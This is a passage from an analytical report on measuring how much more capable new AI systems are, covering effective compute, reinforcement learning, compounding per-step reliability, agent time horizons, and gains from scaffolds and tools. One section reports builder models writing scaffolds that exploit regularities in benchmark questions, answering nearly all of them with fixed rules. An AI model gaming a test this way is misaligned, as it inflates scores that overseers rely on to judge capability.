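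Patel and Han's results show a similar gap. From 2019 to 2025, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better training recipes a 3.7-fold gain, which multiply to 44-fold. But the joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year compounds to only about 15-fold over the six years. Patel and Han still describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because the sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88 percent of the variation in test scores. Effects that add in test scores multiply in compute only if the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

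In both experiments, multiplication overstated the gain almost threefold. This error would make a gate close too early, but a developer can avoid it by comparing the complete new recipe with the complete old one.

A related error is to count one gain under both compute and efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company that buys more chips, which leads to its chips being idle more of the time, and then writes better software to restore the earlier level of use. Counting the new chips as extra compute and the software as an efficiency gain would count the same improvement twice. Measuring compute by the operations actually performed avoids this.

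### The choice of test

Using a single value of *g* also means assuming that a new method helps equally with every task. Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but by 11 on difficult mathematics problems. Efficiency varied far more between individual models. With developer and release period accounted for, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th on MMLU-Pro, and 186 times on mathematics.

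Even the direction of progress can depend on the test. Patel and Han found that a text collection called the Pile gave worse results than an older collection of ordinary web pages. The Pile contains scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, while their benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions in everyday English. A developer that switched from the web pages to the Pile would have scored worse on these benchmarks, although its model might have become better at writing code.

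The estimated contribution of algorithms depends on the target score as well as the subject tested. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes algorithms seem unimportant, because early methods can soon reach it with more compute. A hard target makes algorithms seem to explain almost all the progress, because an early method might need enormous compute to reach it. Heim suggests that a standard basket of benchmarks, like the basket of goods used for an economic statistic, might eventually help. Averaging across the basket would still hide a large gain in one dangerous skill.

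### Progress that loss does not record

Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, where loss is the natural measure. But losses are comparable only when measured on the same text, and a model tends to do better on text that resembles its training data. For this reason, Patel and Han used benchmarks instead. Loss also doesn't capture changes that make a model more useful without making it better at predicting text, such as training it to follow instructions.

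The largest such omission is reinforcement learning (RL). SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip and AI industries, reports in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months OpenAI's gains came from post-training alone. If that is right, a measure based on pretraining loss would have shown no step between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

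The capability scores in *A Rosetta Stone* allow a rough estimate of the omission. GPT-4o scores 1.77 and GPT-5, at a high thinking setting, scores 2.65. With *k* at 0.168, this gain of 0.88 is equivalent to e^(0.88/0.168), or about 190 times as much pretraining compute. The *k* values for the separate Llama families give a range of 80 to 1,500 times, and part of the gain comes from thinking longer. Even an 80-fold increase would pass a fourfold gate three times. Heim expected in 2024 that post-training would add the equivalent of 5 to 20 times the training compute and would not skip several generations of scaling, but that now looks too low.

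### Why a plain sum of FLOP misstates the step

California's law adds RL compute to pretraining compute, which accounts for RL but still mismeasures the size of the scaling step. In a 2025 article, Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter argued that this sum was a reasonable proxy when pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute. It has become less reliable because an operation used for RL can add far more capability than one used for pretraining.

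Epoch AI's main example compares GPT-4o with o1 at a high thinking setting. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on a test of graduate-level science and from 50 to 95 percent on hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. By the scaling law above, 10 percent more pretraining compute would have removed less than 1 percent of the avoidable loss. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI has not disclosed the compute and o1 also thinks for longer. A second example is DeepSeek's R1-Zero. RL raised its score in a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 percent and took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

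One could try to repair the sum by giving RL a weight, *w*. If *R* FLOP of RL improve a model as much as multiplying its pretraining compute *P* by *m*, then each RL operation is worth

*w* = (*m* − 1) × *P*/*R*

pretraining operations. Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on science and mathematics tests. If RL took a tenth of the pretraining compute, *w* is 9/0.1, or 90.

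The weight makes a large difference to the earlier example, in which RL compute grows 20-fold until it equals an unchanged amount of pretraining.

| Value of one RL operation, in pretraining operations | Size of the step |
|---|---|
| 1 (plain sum) | 1.9× |
| 10 | 7.3× |
| 90 | 16.5× |

If RL compute is given a weight of 90, this step crosses a fourfold threshold twice. But no single weight is right, because the value of RL depends on the pretrained model, the grader and the task. A weight measured when RL used a tenth as much compute as pretraining may be much too high when the two use equal amounts.

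The sum can also leave out some compute entirely. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one, and the usual count covers only the small model's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. By the definition of *g*, this is a gain of more than thirtyfold, even though DistilBERT only reproduces what its teacher could already do. Developers also use compute to generate training data and to run reward models, which grade a model's answers during RL. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating data took about a quarter of the pretraining budget. The EU AI Act counts such data generation, but the revoked US executive order did not.

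Epoch AI still considers FLOP counts useful for choosing which models deserve scrutiny, because developers set the compute budget roughly in advance and auditors can check it afterwards. That is nearly enough for a fixed legal threshold, but a gate on step size requires the ratio of two models' effective compute. When most of the added compute is RL, that ratio depends heavily on the weight given to RL compute, which nobody has measured well.

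## Why small gains in per-step reliability have large effects

We could know a new system's effective compute exactly and still not know how much more work it can do. On long tasks, a gain in per-step accuracy that barely shows up on an ordinary test can turn a system that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

### The compounding formula

Suppose a task has *n* steps, an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The agent then completes the task with probability *pⁿ*. To find the length *H* at which it succeeds half the time, set *p^H* equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

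*H* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*) ≈ 0.69 / (1 − *p*)

The approximation works because ln(*p*) is close to −(1 − *p*) when *p* is close to 1. The feasible length is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the error rate, 1 − *p*, so cutting the error rate tenfold makes feasible tasks about ten times as long.

| Reliability per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Success on a 100-step task |
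|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 99% |

Raising per-step reliability from 99 to 99.9 percent, a gain of 0.9 percentage points, makes the longest feasible task ten times longer. The 40-point gain from 50 to 90 percent has a smaller effect, lengthening it from one step to 6.6.

The length of the test tasks determines how much of this effect a developer sees. Increasing per-step reliability from 99 to 99.9 percent raises the success rate by 0.9 points on one-step tasks, 9 points on ten-step tasks and 54 points on 100-step tasks. On 10,000-step tasks the rate barely changes, because both systems nearly always fail. A gate based on test scores therefore needs tasks about as long as the current system can manage, and longer ones as systems improve.

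The formula first became well known as an argument against language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces the argument to the computer scientist Yann LeCun. If each token has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, only 37 percent of 100-token outputs are free of errors, and much longer outputs are almost certain to contain at least one.

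Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same algebra in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. For the feasible length to double six times, from one step to 64, reliability per step has to rise from 50 percent to 71, 84, 92, 96, 98 and 99 percent. Each doubling requires a smaller gain, from 21 points for the first to about one for the last. Progress on a benchmark of short questions can therefore appear to stall while the length of the tasks systems can complete keeps growing steadily.

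### Execution without planning

A model may fail a long task because it planned badly, lacked knowledge, or made mistakes carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure execution alone, so they supplied both the plan and the knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It had to answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning.

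The main experiment used two families of freely downloadable models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with between 4 and 32 billion weights. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half the runs to contain a mistake. Reaching that point in 15 turns corresponds to an accuracy of about 95.5 percent. First-turn accuracy was a poor guide to later accuracy partly because the first turn was easier. The total started at zero, so the model did not have to do any addition.

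Larger models lasted for many more turns, and the benefit of size did not seem to diminish. Sinha and colleagues tested at most four sizes from each family, too few to fit a scaling law. Still, the task required no extra knowledge or cleverness, so the larger models must have been more reliable. Combining several answers from one model did not produce the same improvement.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as a run went on. The growing length of the history or the mistakes in it might have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors they inserted, the worse the models did. Models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they too got worse when the history contained mistakes. Sinha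 and colleagues call this "self-conditioning" and suggest that it happens because pretraining favours the most likely continuation, and a history full of errors is likely to continue with more.

Versions of Qwen3 trained with RL to think before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The RL may have made them less likely to continue the pattern, or they may have benefited from not having their earlier thinking in the context, which let them start each turn afresh. Deleting the history also helped the models that did not think, which makes the second explanation plausible. Self-conditioning doesn't change the basic formula, which assumes that the first error makes the task fail. It matters when an agent could still recover from an error but has to continue with its mistakes in context.

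Sinha and colleagues also gave each model many words at once and looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If every addition were equally reliable, these lengths would imply accuracies per step of about 99.99, 99.95 and 99.81 percent. A difference of 0.04 percentage points per step would then explain why GPT-5's list was five times as long as Claude 4 Sonnet's. DeepSeek-V3, answering without written reasoning, failed at four steps, while R1, its thinking counterpart, could execute more than 100.

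Adding up numbers differs greatly from agentic work, which involves many possible actions and often several good plans. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for success on long real tasks. They also counted any mistake as a failure, although an agent can sometimes correct its mistakes.

### A half-life for agents

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured task length in minutes of human work. The research organisation METR had run agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and estimated how long each would take a person. METR used the results to calculate each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the agent completes at a stated success rate.

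Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, provided it has not failed already. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. If the hazard is constant, the success rate on a task of *t* minutes is

*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*T*₅₀),

where *T*₅₀ is the 50 percent time horizon, which Ord compared to the half-life of a radioactive element. An agent with an even chance of completing a day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work.

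The constant-hazard model predicts that every agent's 80 percent horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, of its 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, METR estimated an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise. Across six agents, his curve fitted about as well as METR's with one adjustable parameter instead of two, though he had not made a formal statistical comparison. The curve did not fit human performance. People succeeded on about half the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard implied a success rate of 6 percent at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20 percent.

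In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. A new analysis of METR's data had added a shape parameter, *k*:

*S*(*t*) = 0.5^((*t*/*T*₅₀)^*k*)

The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The best fits were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. At 0.6, an agent's success rate on tasks four times as long as its 50 percent horizon is 20 percent, compared with 6 percent under a constant hazard. But an agent with a 50 percent horizon of one hour would have a 99 percent horizon of only about 3 seconds, rather than 52. METR's own curve fits slightly better than the one with *k* at 0.6 and gives a 99 percent horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concluded that horizons at this level of reliability, which much useful work requires, are very uncertain.

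Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such curves can't establish a falling hazard. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of failing per minute on half the tasks of every length, and a 10 percent chance on the other half. The average hazard starts at 5.5 percent. After an hour, almost all the surviving attempts are on the easier tasks, so the average has fallen to about 1 percent, although the hazard never changed on any task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

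Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard is constant. If it is, two successes on a 30-minute task are as likely as one success on an equally difficult 60-minute task, so the horizon for four successes out of four should be a quarter of the single-run horizon. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's data, in which the four-run horizon was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. In Zhao's model, this corresponds to a *k* of about 1.6, which means the hazard rises during a task.

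Zhao's tests found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five most capable models in METR's older data, comparisons between separate batches of runs suggested a rising one. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed against the clock, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, so a high *k* might just mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human time. Settling this would require running agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues did with their additions.

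The dispute matters because *k* determines how much a gain in reliability lengthens an agent's time horizons. Halving the hazard at every moment doubles all of them if *k* is 1, but multiplies them by 3.2 if *k* is 0.6 and by only 1.5 if *k* is 1.6.

### Errors that an agent can undo

The weakest assumption in the basic formula is that every error is fatal. A programmer makes mistakes all day and fixes most of them. Suppose an agent notices and undoes a share *r* of its errors before they do lasting damage. Only the remaining errors count, so

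*H* ≈ 0.69 / [(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)].

An agent that is 99 percent reliable per step and repairs 90 percent of its errors can handle 693 steps, as many as a 99.9 percent reliable agent that repairs none. If it learns to repair 99 percent, it can handle tasks ten times as long, even though it makes mistakes just as often. A test of single-step accuracy would not detect this improvement.

The value of *r* depends on how likely an error is to be repaired before it becomes irreversible. If an error has a chance *a* of repair at each step and a chance *b* of becoming irreversible, *r* is *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* at 30 percent and *b* at 10 percent, *r* is 75 percent and feasible tasks are four times as long as without recovery. *b* is low for an agent editing files that it can restore and high for one sending payments. The formula doesn't include the time and money spent on repairs.

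*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides recovery into detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. An agent that succeeds at each of these 80 percent of the time repairs only about half of its errors. The paper also hypothesizes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to fix. If so, worse recovery would offset part of the gain in reliability. If *p* rose from 99 to 99.9 percent while *r* fell from 90 to 50 percent, feasible tasks would become only twice as long, compared with ten times as long if *r* stayed the same.

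Agents do recover from errors, especially when something alerts them to the problem. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) examined successful runs on 36 tasks. In 39 to 44 percent of them, depending on the agent's training, the agent had made an error and then repaired it. In the survival game *ASIWorld* (2026), most agents eventually got past explicit error messages, though one had 468 attempts rejected while placing seven structures. They had more trouble when they forgot something and got no message about it.

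Silent errors are harder to correct. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the larger of their two collections, the original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the mistaken belief or plan. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover. It does suggest that restoring an earlier state would often not be enough. This would have worked in 35 runs, but in 56 the agent would have repeated a faulty plan, brief or stopping rule. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents seldom recover from their first mistake,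 but treats the finding as provisional because its samples are small.

Recovery can also change without any change to the model. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) gave a small model either a full or a compact description of its situation. On one set of tasks, among runs that contained an invalid action, the model succeeded in 1 of 40 with the full description and 12 of 21 with the compact one. The difference was much smaller on tasks with several valid routes, where the model succeeded in 2 of 40 such runs with the full description and 6 of 36 with the compact one.

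### Correlated errors and unequal steps

Errors tend to cluster, and this can make the formula badly wrong. Suppose an agent errs on 1 percent of steps on average, but all the errors occur in a tenth of its runs, where it fails at 10 percent of steps. It then completes about 90 percent of 100-step tasks, rather than the 37 percent the formula predicts. Cutting its errors tenfold raises this only to 94 percent. Real agents show something like this pattern. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that repeated runs of a task in METR's data all succeeded or all failed 83 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent if the runs were independent.

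Arbuzov and colleagues object that most steps hardly matter. They draw on research in which only 5 to 10 percent of the tokens in a text depended on distant context, and argue that these key tokens carry most of the risk. If a task has *m* key steps among *n*, the chance of success is roughly

(1 − *e*₁)^*m* × (1 − *e*₂)^(*n* − *m*),

where *e*₁ is the error rate on key steps and *e*₂ the much lower rate on the rest. Take a 1,000-step task with 20 key steps, a 2 percent error rate on those and almost none elsewhere. The agent succeeds 67 percent of the time, whereas a uniform 2 percent error rate would make success practically impossible. If a longer task adds few key steps, its success rate barely falls.

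Compounding still applies to the key steps, so the objection mainly changes which steps to count. Halving the error rate on the 20 key steps raises success from 67 to 82 percent. The resulting gain in task length depends on how quickly key steps accumulate, and Arbuzov and colleagues did not fit their model to data. Their evidence also comes mainly from text, where a slip in wording may be harmless, whereas a long software task may keep requiring new decisions.

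Unequal difficulty makes averages misleading in another way. Suppose a 100-step task has 99 steps that are 99.99 percent reliable and one that is 50 percent reliable. Making the easy steps perfect raises the task's success rate from 49.5 to 50 percent, while making the hard step 90 percent reliable raises it to 89 percent, although average reliability per step increases by only 0.4 percentage points. A developer who tracks average reliability could therefore overlook a large gain in task success, or expect one that doesn't happen.

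### Consistent success on easy questions

Compounding also affects short tasks that a system must repeat. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86 percent. A model that is right 97 percent of the time would get five independent attempts all right about 86 percent of the time.

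The choice of measure changes how far apart these five models appear. All of them scored 100 percent when one success in four tries was enough. Their scores differed by about two points on single tries and by 12 points on consistent success, where they ranged from 80.5 to 92.4 percent. A developer who compared two such models by the best of four tries would see no step between them, even if only one was dependable enough to leave unattended.

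Kelly and colleagues built each family around a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so models are probably more consistent on ordinary easy questions. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra thinking helped much less with perception than with text. The models also gave single answers without tools. An agent might be more consistent than these scores suggest if it checks its work, or less consistent if it builds each answer on the last.

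## Experiments that add tools, scaffolds or fine-tuning to a fixed model

An agent may correct more of its errors because the software around it changes, while the model stays the same. To isolate such a gain, an experimenter holds the base model fixed and runs the same test with and without one enhancement, such as a web browser, a new scaffold or fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is a short further stage of training, often on one kind of task. It changes the weights, so "fixed" then refers to the pretrained model at the start.

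*ReCreate* (2026) applies this design to five scaffolds built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, using 300 problems from open-source software projects. The best scaffold solved 147 problems. Together, the five scaffolds solved 184 different problems, but only 52 were solved by all five. A developer who tested GPT-4o with only the best scaffold would therefore have missed 37 problems that the model could solve with another. Some of those 37 may be due to chance, since five runs of a single scaffold would also solve more problems in total than one run.

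### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a general-knowledge quiz may represent very different amounts of progress. The compute-equivalent gain puts both on one scale. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match an improvement made another way. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it in four steps:

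1. Score a model trained with *C* FLOP, without the enhancement.
2. Score it again with the enhancement.
3. On the curve of unaided models' scores against training compute, find the compute *C*′ at which an unaided model would reach the second score.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

Suppose unaided models score 40 percent at 10²³ FLOP and 50 percent at 10²⁴, and the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The 10²³ FLOP model scores 47 percent with a web browser. An unaided model would need 10²³·⁷ FLOP to match that score, so the browser's compute-equivalent gain is 10⁰·⁷, or about 5.

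If each tenfold increase in compute adds *s* points and the enhancement adds *d*, the gain is 10^(*d*/*s*), which is very sensitive to *s*. If tenfold compute added two points instead of ten, the same seven points from the browser would count as a gain of about 3,200. A very large gain may therefore mean only that more pretraining hardly helps on that test. Davidson and colleagues calculated a gain of 1.2 million for one combination of fine-tuning and repeated attempts at mathematics problems, and they considered some of their estimates from this method implausibly high.

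When there are too few models to draw a curve, a small enhanced model that beats a large unaided one still gives a lower bound on the gain, measured in equivalent training compute. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outscored GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20-fold.

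The measure is undefined for many agents. For example, a bare language model cannot operate a laboratory robot, however far it is scaled up, so no value of *C*′ exists. One could compare two scaffolds instead, but Davidson and colleagues found little data for such comparisons in 2023.

### The 2023 estimates

Davidson and colleagues applied the method to published results for five kinds of enhancement: tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Most gains were above 5 and many were above 20.

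| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of training compute | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | More than 20 on facts and arithmetic; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | More than 13 on one question-answering test | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10× |
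| An agent that searches over possible actions | More than 10 on a programming test | None | 80× |
| A trained verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200× |
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

A fivefold gain would have exceeded Anthropic's old fourfold threshold if the company had counted it toward effective compute. But unlike more pretraining, most of these enhancements improved the model only in particular domains. Fine-tuning usually used less than 1 percent of the original training compute, though some other enhancements required far more inference compute.

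Davidson and colleagues relied on results from the papers that introduced each enhancement rather than running their own experiments. Those papers' authors had reason to choose tests that made their enhancements look good. Davidson and colleagues also suspected that the gains from different enhancements overlap, as gains in pretraining efficiency do, but had too little data to check.

At least one estimate shrank when it was recalculated with other models. The gain of more than 9 from step-by-step reasoning came from Google's PaLM family, whose largest model was undertrained for its size. This made extra compute look less useful than it was and inflated the gain. An appendix repeats the calculation with models that had probably been trained better, on tests that were mostly less mathematical. The gain was only 1.2 to 2 on seven of the eight tests, and the eighth gave a meaningless result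 because the larger unaided model did worse than the smaller one. RL has also trained current reasoning models to work step by step without a prompt, so adding the old gain to their scores would count the same benefit twice.

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, work done for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, Eli and Joel tried to extend the 2023 figures into a trend. They concluded that the data were insufficient and that someone needed to run experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a similar experiment on training algorithms, run on a small version of GPT-2. An experiment on tools or scaffolds would need a family of equally well-trained models in several sizes, which frontier developers are most likely to have.

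### Scaffolds written by stronger models

People wrote the scaffolds in the 2023 review, but in *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) strong models wrote them for weaker ones. Each builder model received a labelled sample of 5 percent of the questions and a demonstration of how to call the target model. It could write any program around the target, test it on the sample and revise it. The experimenters then scored the finished scaffold on 3,900 questions about what characters in a story believe or want.

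In 57 of the 72 runs, the target was GPT-5.4-mini, which averaged 0.488 unaided. With a scaffold it averaged 0.763, a gain of 0.275, and it beat the unaided score in every run. With the best scaffold, written by GPT-5.5, it scored 0.912. The full-sized GPT-5.4 scored 0.619 unaided, so on these questions adding a good scaffold raised the score more than switching to the larger model did.

It is less clear that the target became more capable. Some of the best scaffolds answered 98 percent or more of the questions with ordinary code and hardly called GPT-5.4-mini. Their builders had noticed regularities in the questions and written rules to exploit them. In the runs where Qian and colleagues could trace each answer to its source, accuracy rose with the share of questions that code or fixed rules answered (correlation 0.72). Dangerous tasks may have fewer such regularities than a benchmark, and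 the study did not include anything like a long software project.

Even so, the experiment suggests that testing only the new model would miss one kind of scaling step. When a developer releases a strong model, customers can use it to write scaffolds that improve the older and cheaper models they already have. The model that writes the scaffold need not be strong, since GPT-5.4-mini raised its own score by 0.17 to 0.22 when it wrote the scaffold.

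### Training a scaffold's gain into the model

Developers can train a model on records of what it did inside a scaffold, hoping it will then work without the scaffold. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) shows that this can fail even when the model performs every step correctly.

Their proof concerns finding a route through a network of *N* points joined by one-way links. The model only has to determine whether a link runs from one point to another. The scaffold keeps a list of the points it has reached and queries the model about further links until it finds the destination or runs out of points, which takes at most *N*² queries. Without the scaffold, the model receives the whole map and must decide in one pass whether a route exists. A model has a fixed number of layers, so one pass can perform only a fixed number of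 operations in sequence, however long the route. Gai and colleagues prove that no such model of practical size can solve every case, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory (NL ⊄ TC⁰).

A short stretch of written reasoning does not remove the limit. If the model may write 3 × log₂ *n* binary symbols about an input of length *n*, there are only 2^(3 log₂ *n*) = *n*³ possible texts. A circuit of fixed depth could check all of them in parallel, so the reasoning adds no fundamental power. The proof does not extend to much longer reasoning.

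Gai and colleagues put Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights, in a scaffold that called it 85 times per competition mathematics problem. This raised accuracy from about 31 percent to 43.6 percent. A model of the same size trained on the scaffold's records levelled off near 36 percent, achieving about two fifths of the scaffold's gain. A 4-billion-weight model trained the same way matched the scaffold and then surpassed it. In a separate arithmetic task, longer written reasoning also closed the gap.

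The proof and the experiments don't imply that frontier models will always need scaffolds, since frontier models are far larger and reason at much greater length. But the results do give developers a reason to test a new model both alone and inside the old scaffold, even after training it on that scaffold's records.

### Whether stronger models gain less

If better models can plan and check their own work, scaffolds should matter less as models improve. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives figures that fit this. On a coding benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6 and 53.6 percent across six scaffolds. The later Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8 percent in a scaffold of roughly 100 lines and 77.6 percent in a far more elaborate one. The spread fell from 20 points to less than one, although the spread across two scaffolds would tend to be smaller than across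 six anyway.

Qian and colleagues also found smaller gains for a stronger target. The same five builders raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 0.262 on average, but raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score, which started at 0.761, by only 0.110. In 9 of 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, the scaffold lowered Gemini's score. Scaffolds helped most where the target still made many mistakes, so Gemini's smaller gains may be due more to the tests being easy than to the model being strong.

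*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on easier and harder questions from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The scaffolds were a basic loop of reasoning and action, a planner-actor-rater team, and a planner followed by an executor. Starace preregistered the prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

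| Model | Best minus worst scaffold, easier questions | Best minus worst scaffold, harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

The prediction held on the easier questions but failed on the harder ones, where the strongest Claude model rose from 56 to 84 percent, although GPT-5.5 varied by only 6 points. The table leaves out runs spoiled by a fault in Anthropic's interface. Counting those as wrong answers cuts the Claude model's 28-point gain to 14 points. The basic loop also had somewhat different tools from the other two scaffolds, and Starace switched off the models' extended thinking, which might have replaced some of the planning that the scaffolds supplied.

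Extra inference does not explain the result. On the harder questions, the basic loop averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 and 6 for the other scaffolds, and wrote more text. But when a tool call failed, it reached the right answer only 38 percent of the time, compared with 57 and 51 percent for the others.

Changing the scaffold can even reverse the apparent direction of a step. On the harder questions, GPT-5.5 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by at least six points in the basic loop, but Gemini led by about four with the planner and executor. Differences this small may be noise, but a developer who compared the two models in only one scaffold could not tell whether their ranking depended on it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), which also tests combinations of models and scaffolds, notes that researchers rarely measure how much of an agent's gain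 comes from each.

Small changes can still matter for newer models. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, changed one instruction to an agent running on GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, encouraging it to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A script then reminded it of the goal and told it to continue. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, scores rose by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points. The new instruction also made the agent more expensive to run on these games, so extra inference may account for part of the gain. A scaffold designed for the games scored higher still, although it supplied no extra rules or solutions. On practical command-line tasks, the new instruction made little difference.

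These two studies are the most relevant to frontier systems, because they tested recent leading models on tasks those models often failed. They suggest that scaffolds stop helping on tasks a model has nearly mastered but still help on harder ones. Neither study expresses its gains in training compute, so their results can't be used to work out how many times over a fourfold gate would have been crossed.

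### Gains the developer cannot foresee

Goemans and colleagues divide the gains that do not come from the base model into three classes. Inference gains come from using more computing power when the model runs. Systems gains come from tools, scaffolds, elaborate prompts and narrow fine-tuning. Asset gains come from restricted resources that the developer lacks, such as a government's classified data. Real systems often combine these gains. For example, an agent that looks for software flaws may need both better tools and enough computing power to try many attacks.

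They argue that simple additions help less as models become more competent, whereas complex systems with many tools can help more. This fits the difference between Starace's easier and harder questions. This trend also makes the developer's task harder with every scaling step, because a better model can use scaffolds that would have been useless before. A developer has limited time to search for such scaffolds before release, while outsiders can keep searching as long as the model is available. In autumn 2025, for example, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for a cyber-espionage campaign.

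Goemans and colleagues consider inference gains the easiest of the three to forecast, because these gains have begun to follow scaling laws. Systems gains are harder to extrapolate, and even the present size of asset gains is hard to establish. They cite a thousandfold compute-equivalent gain from specialised data as evidence that asset gains could be large, but the figure comes from Davidson and colleagues, who doubted some of their own estimates of that size.

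A model's maximum capability is hard to determine, so Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers ask what a person with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. Davidson and colleagues had already recommended treating pre-release scores as a lower bound on capability and introducing safeguards early. The safety margin would have to be wide, because a single enhancement with a gain of 5 on the dangerous skill would have exceeded the 1.5-fold margin in Anthropic's 2023 policy by more than a factor of three.

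## Experiments that vary thinking time, and capability reported as a cost-performance curve

Inference compute is easier to vary than a scaffold. An experimenter can keep the model, tools and questions fixed and change only how many tokens the model may use. This gives each system a curve of scores across token budgets, so two systems have to be compared by their curves.

### Longer reasoning and more attempts

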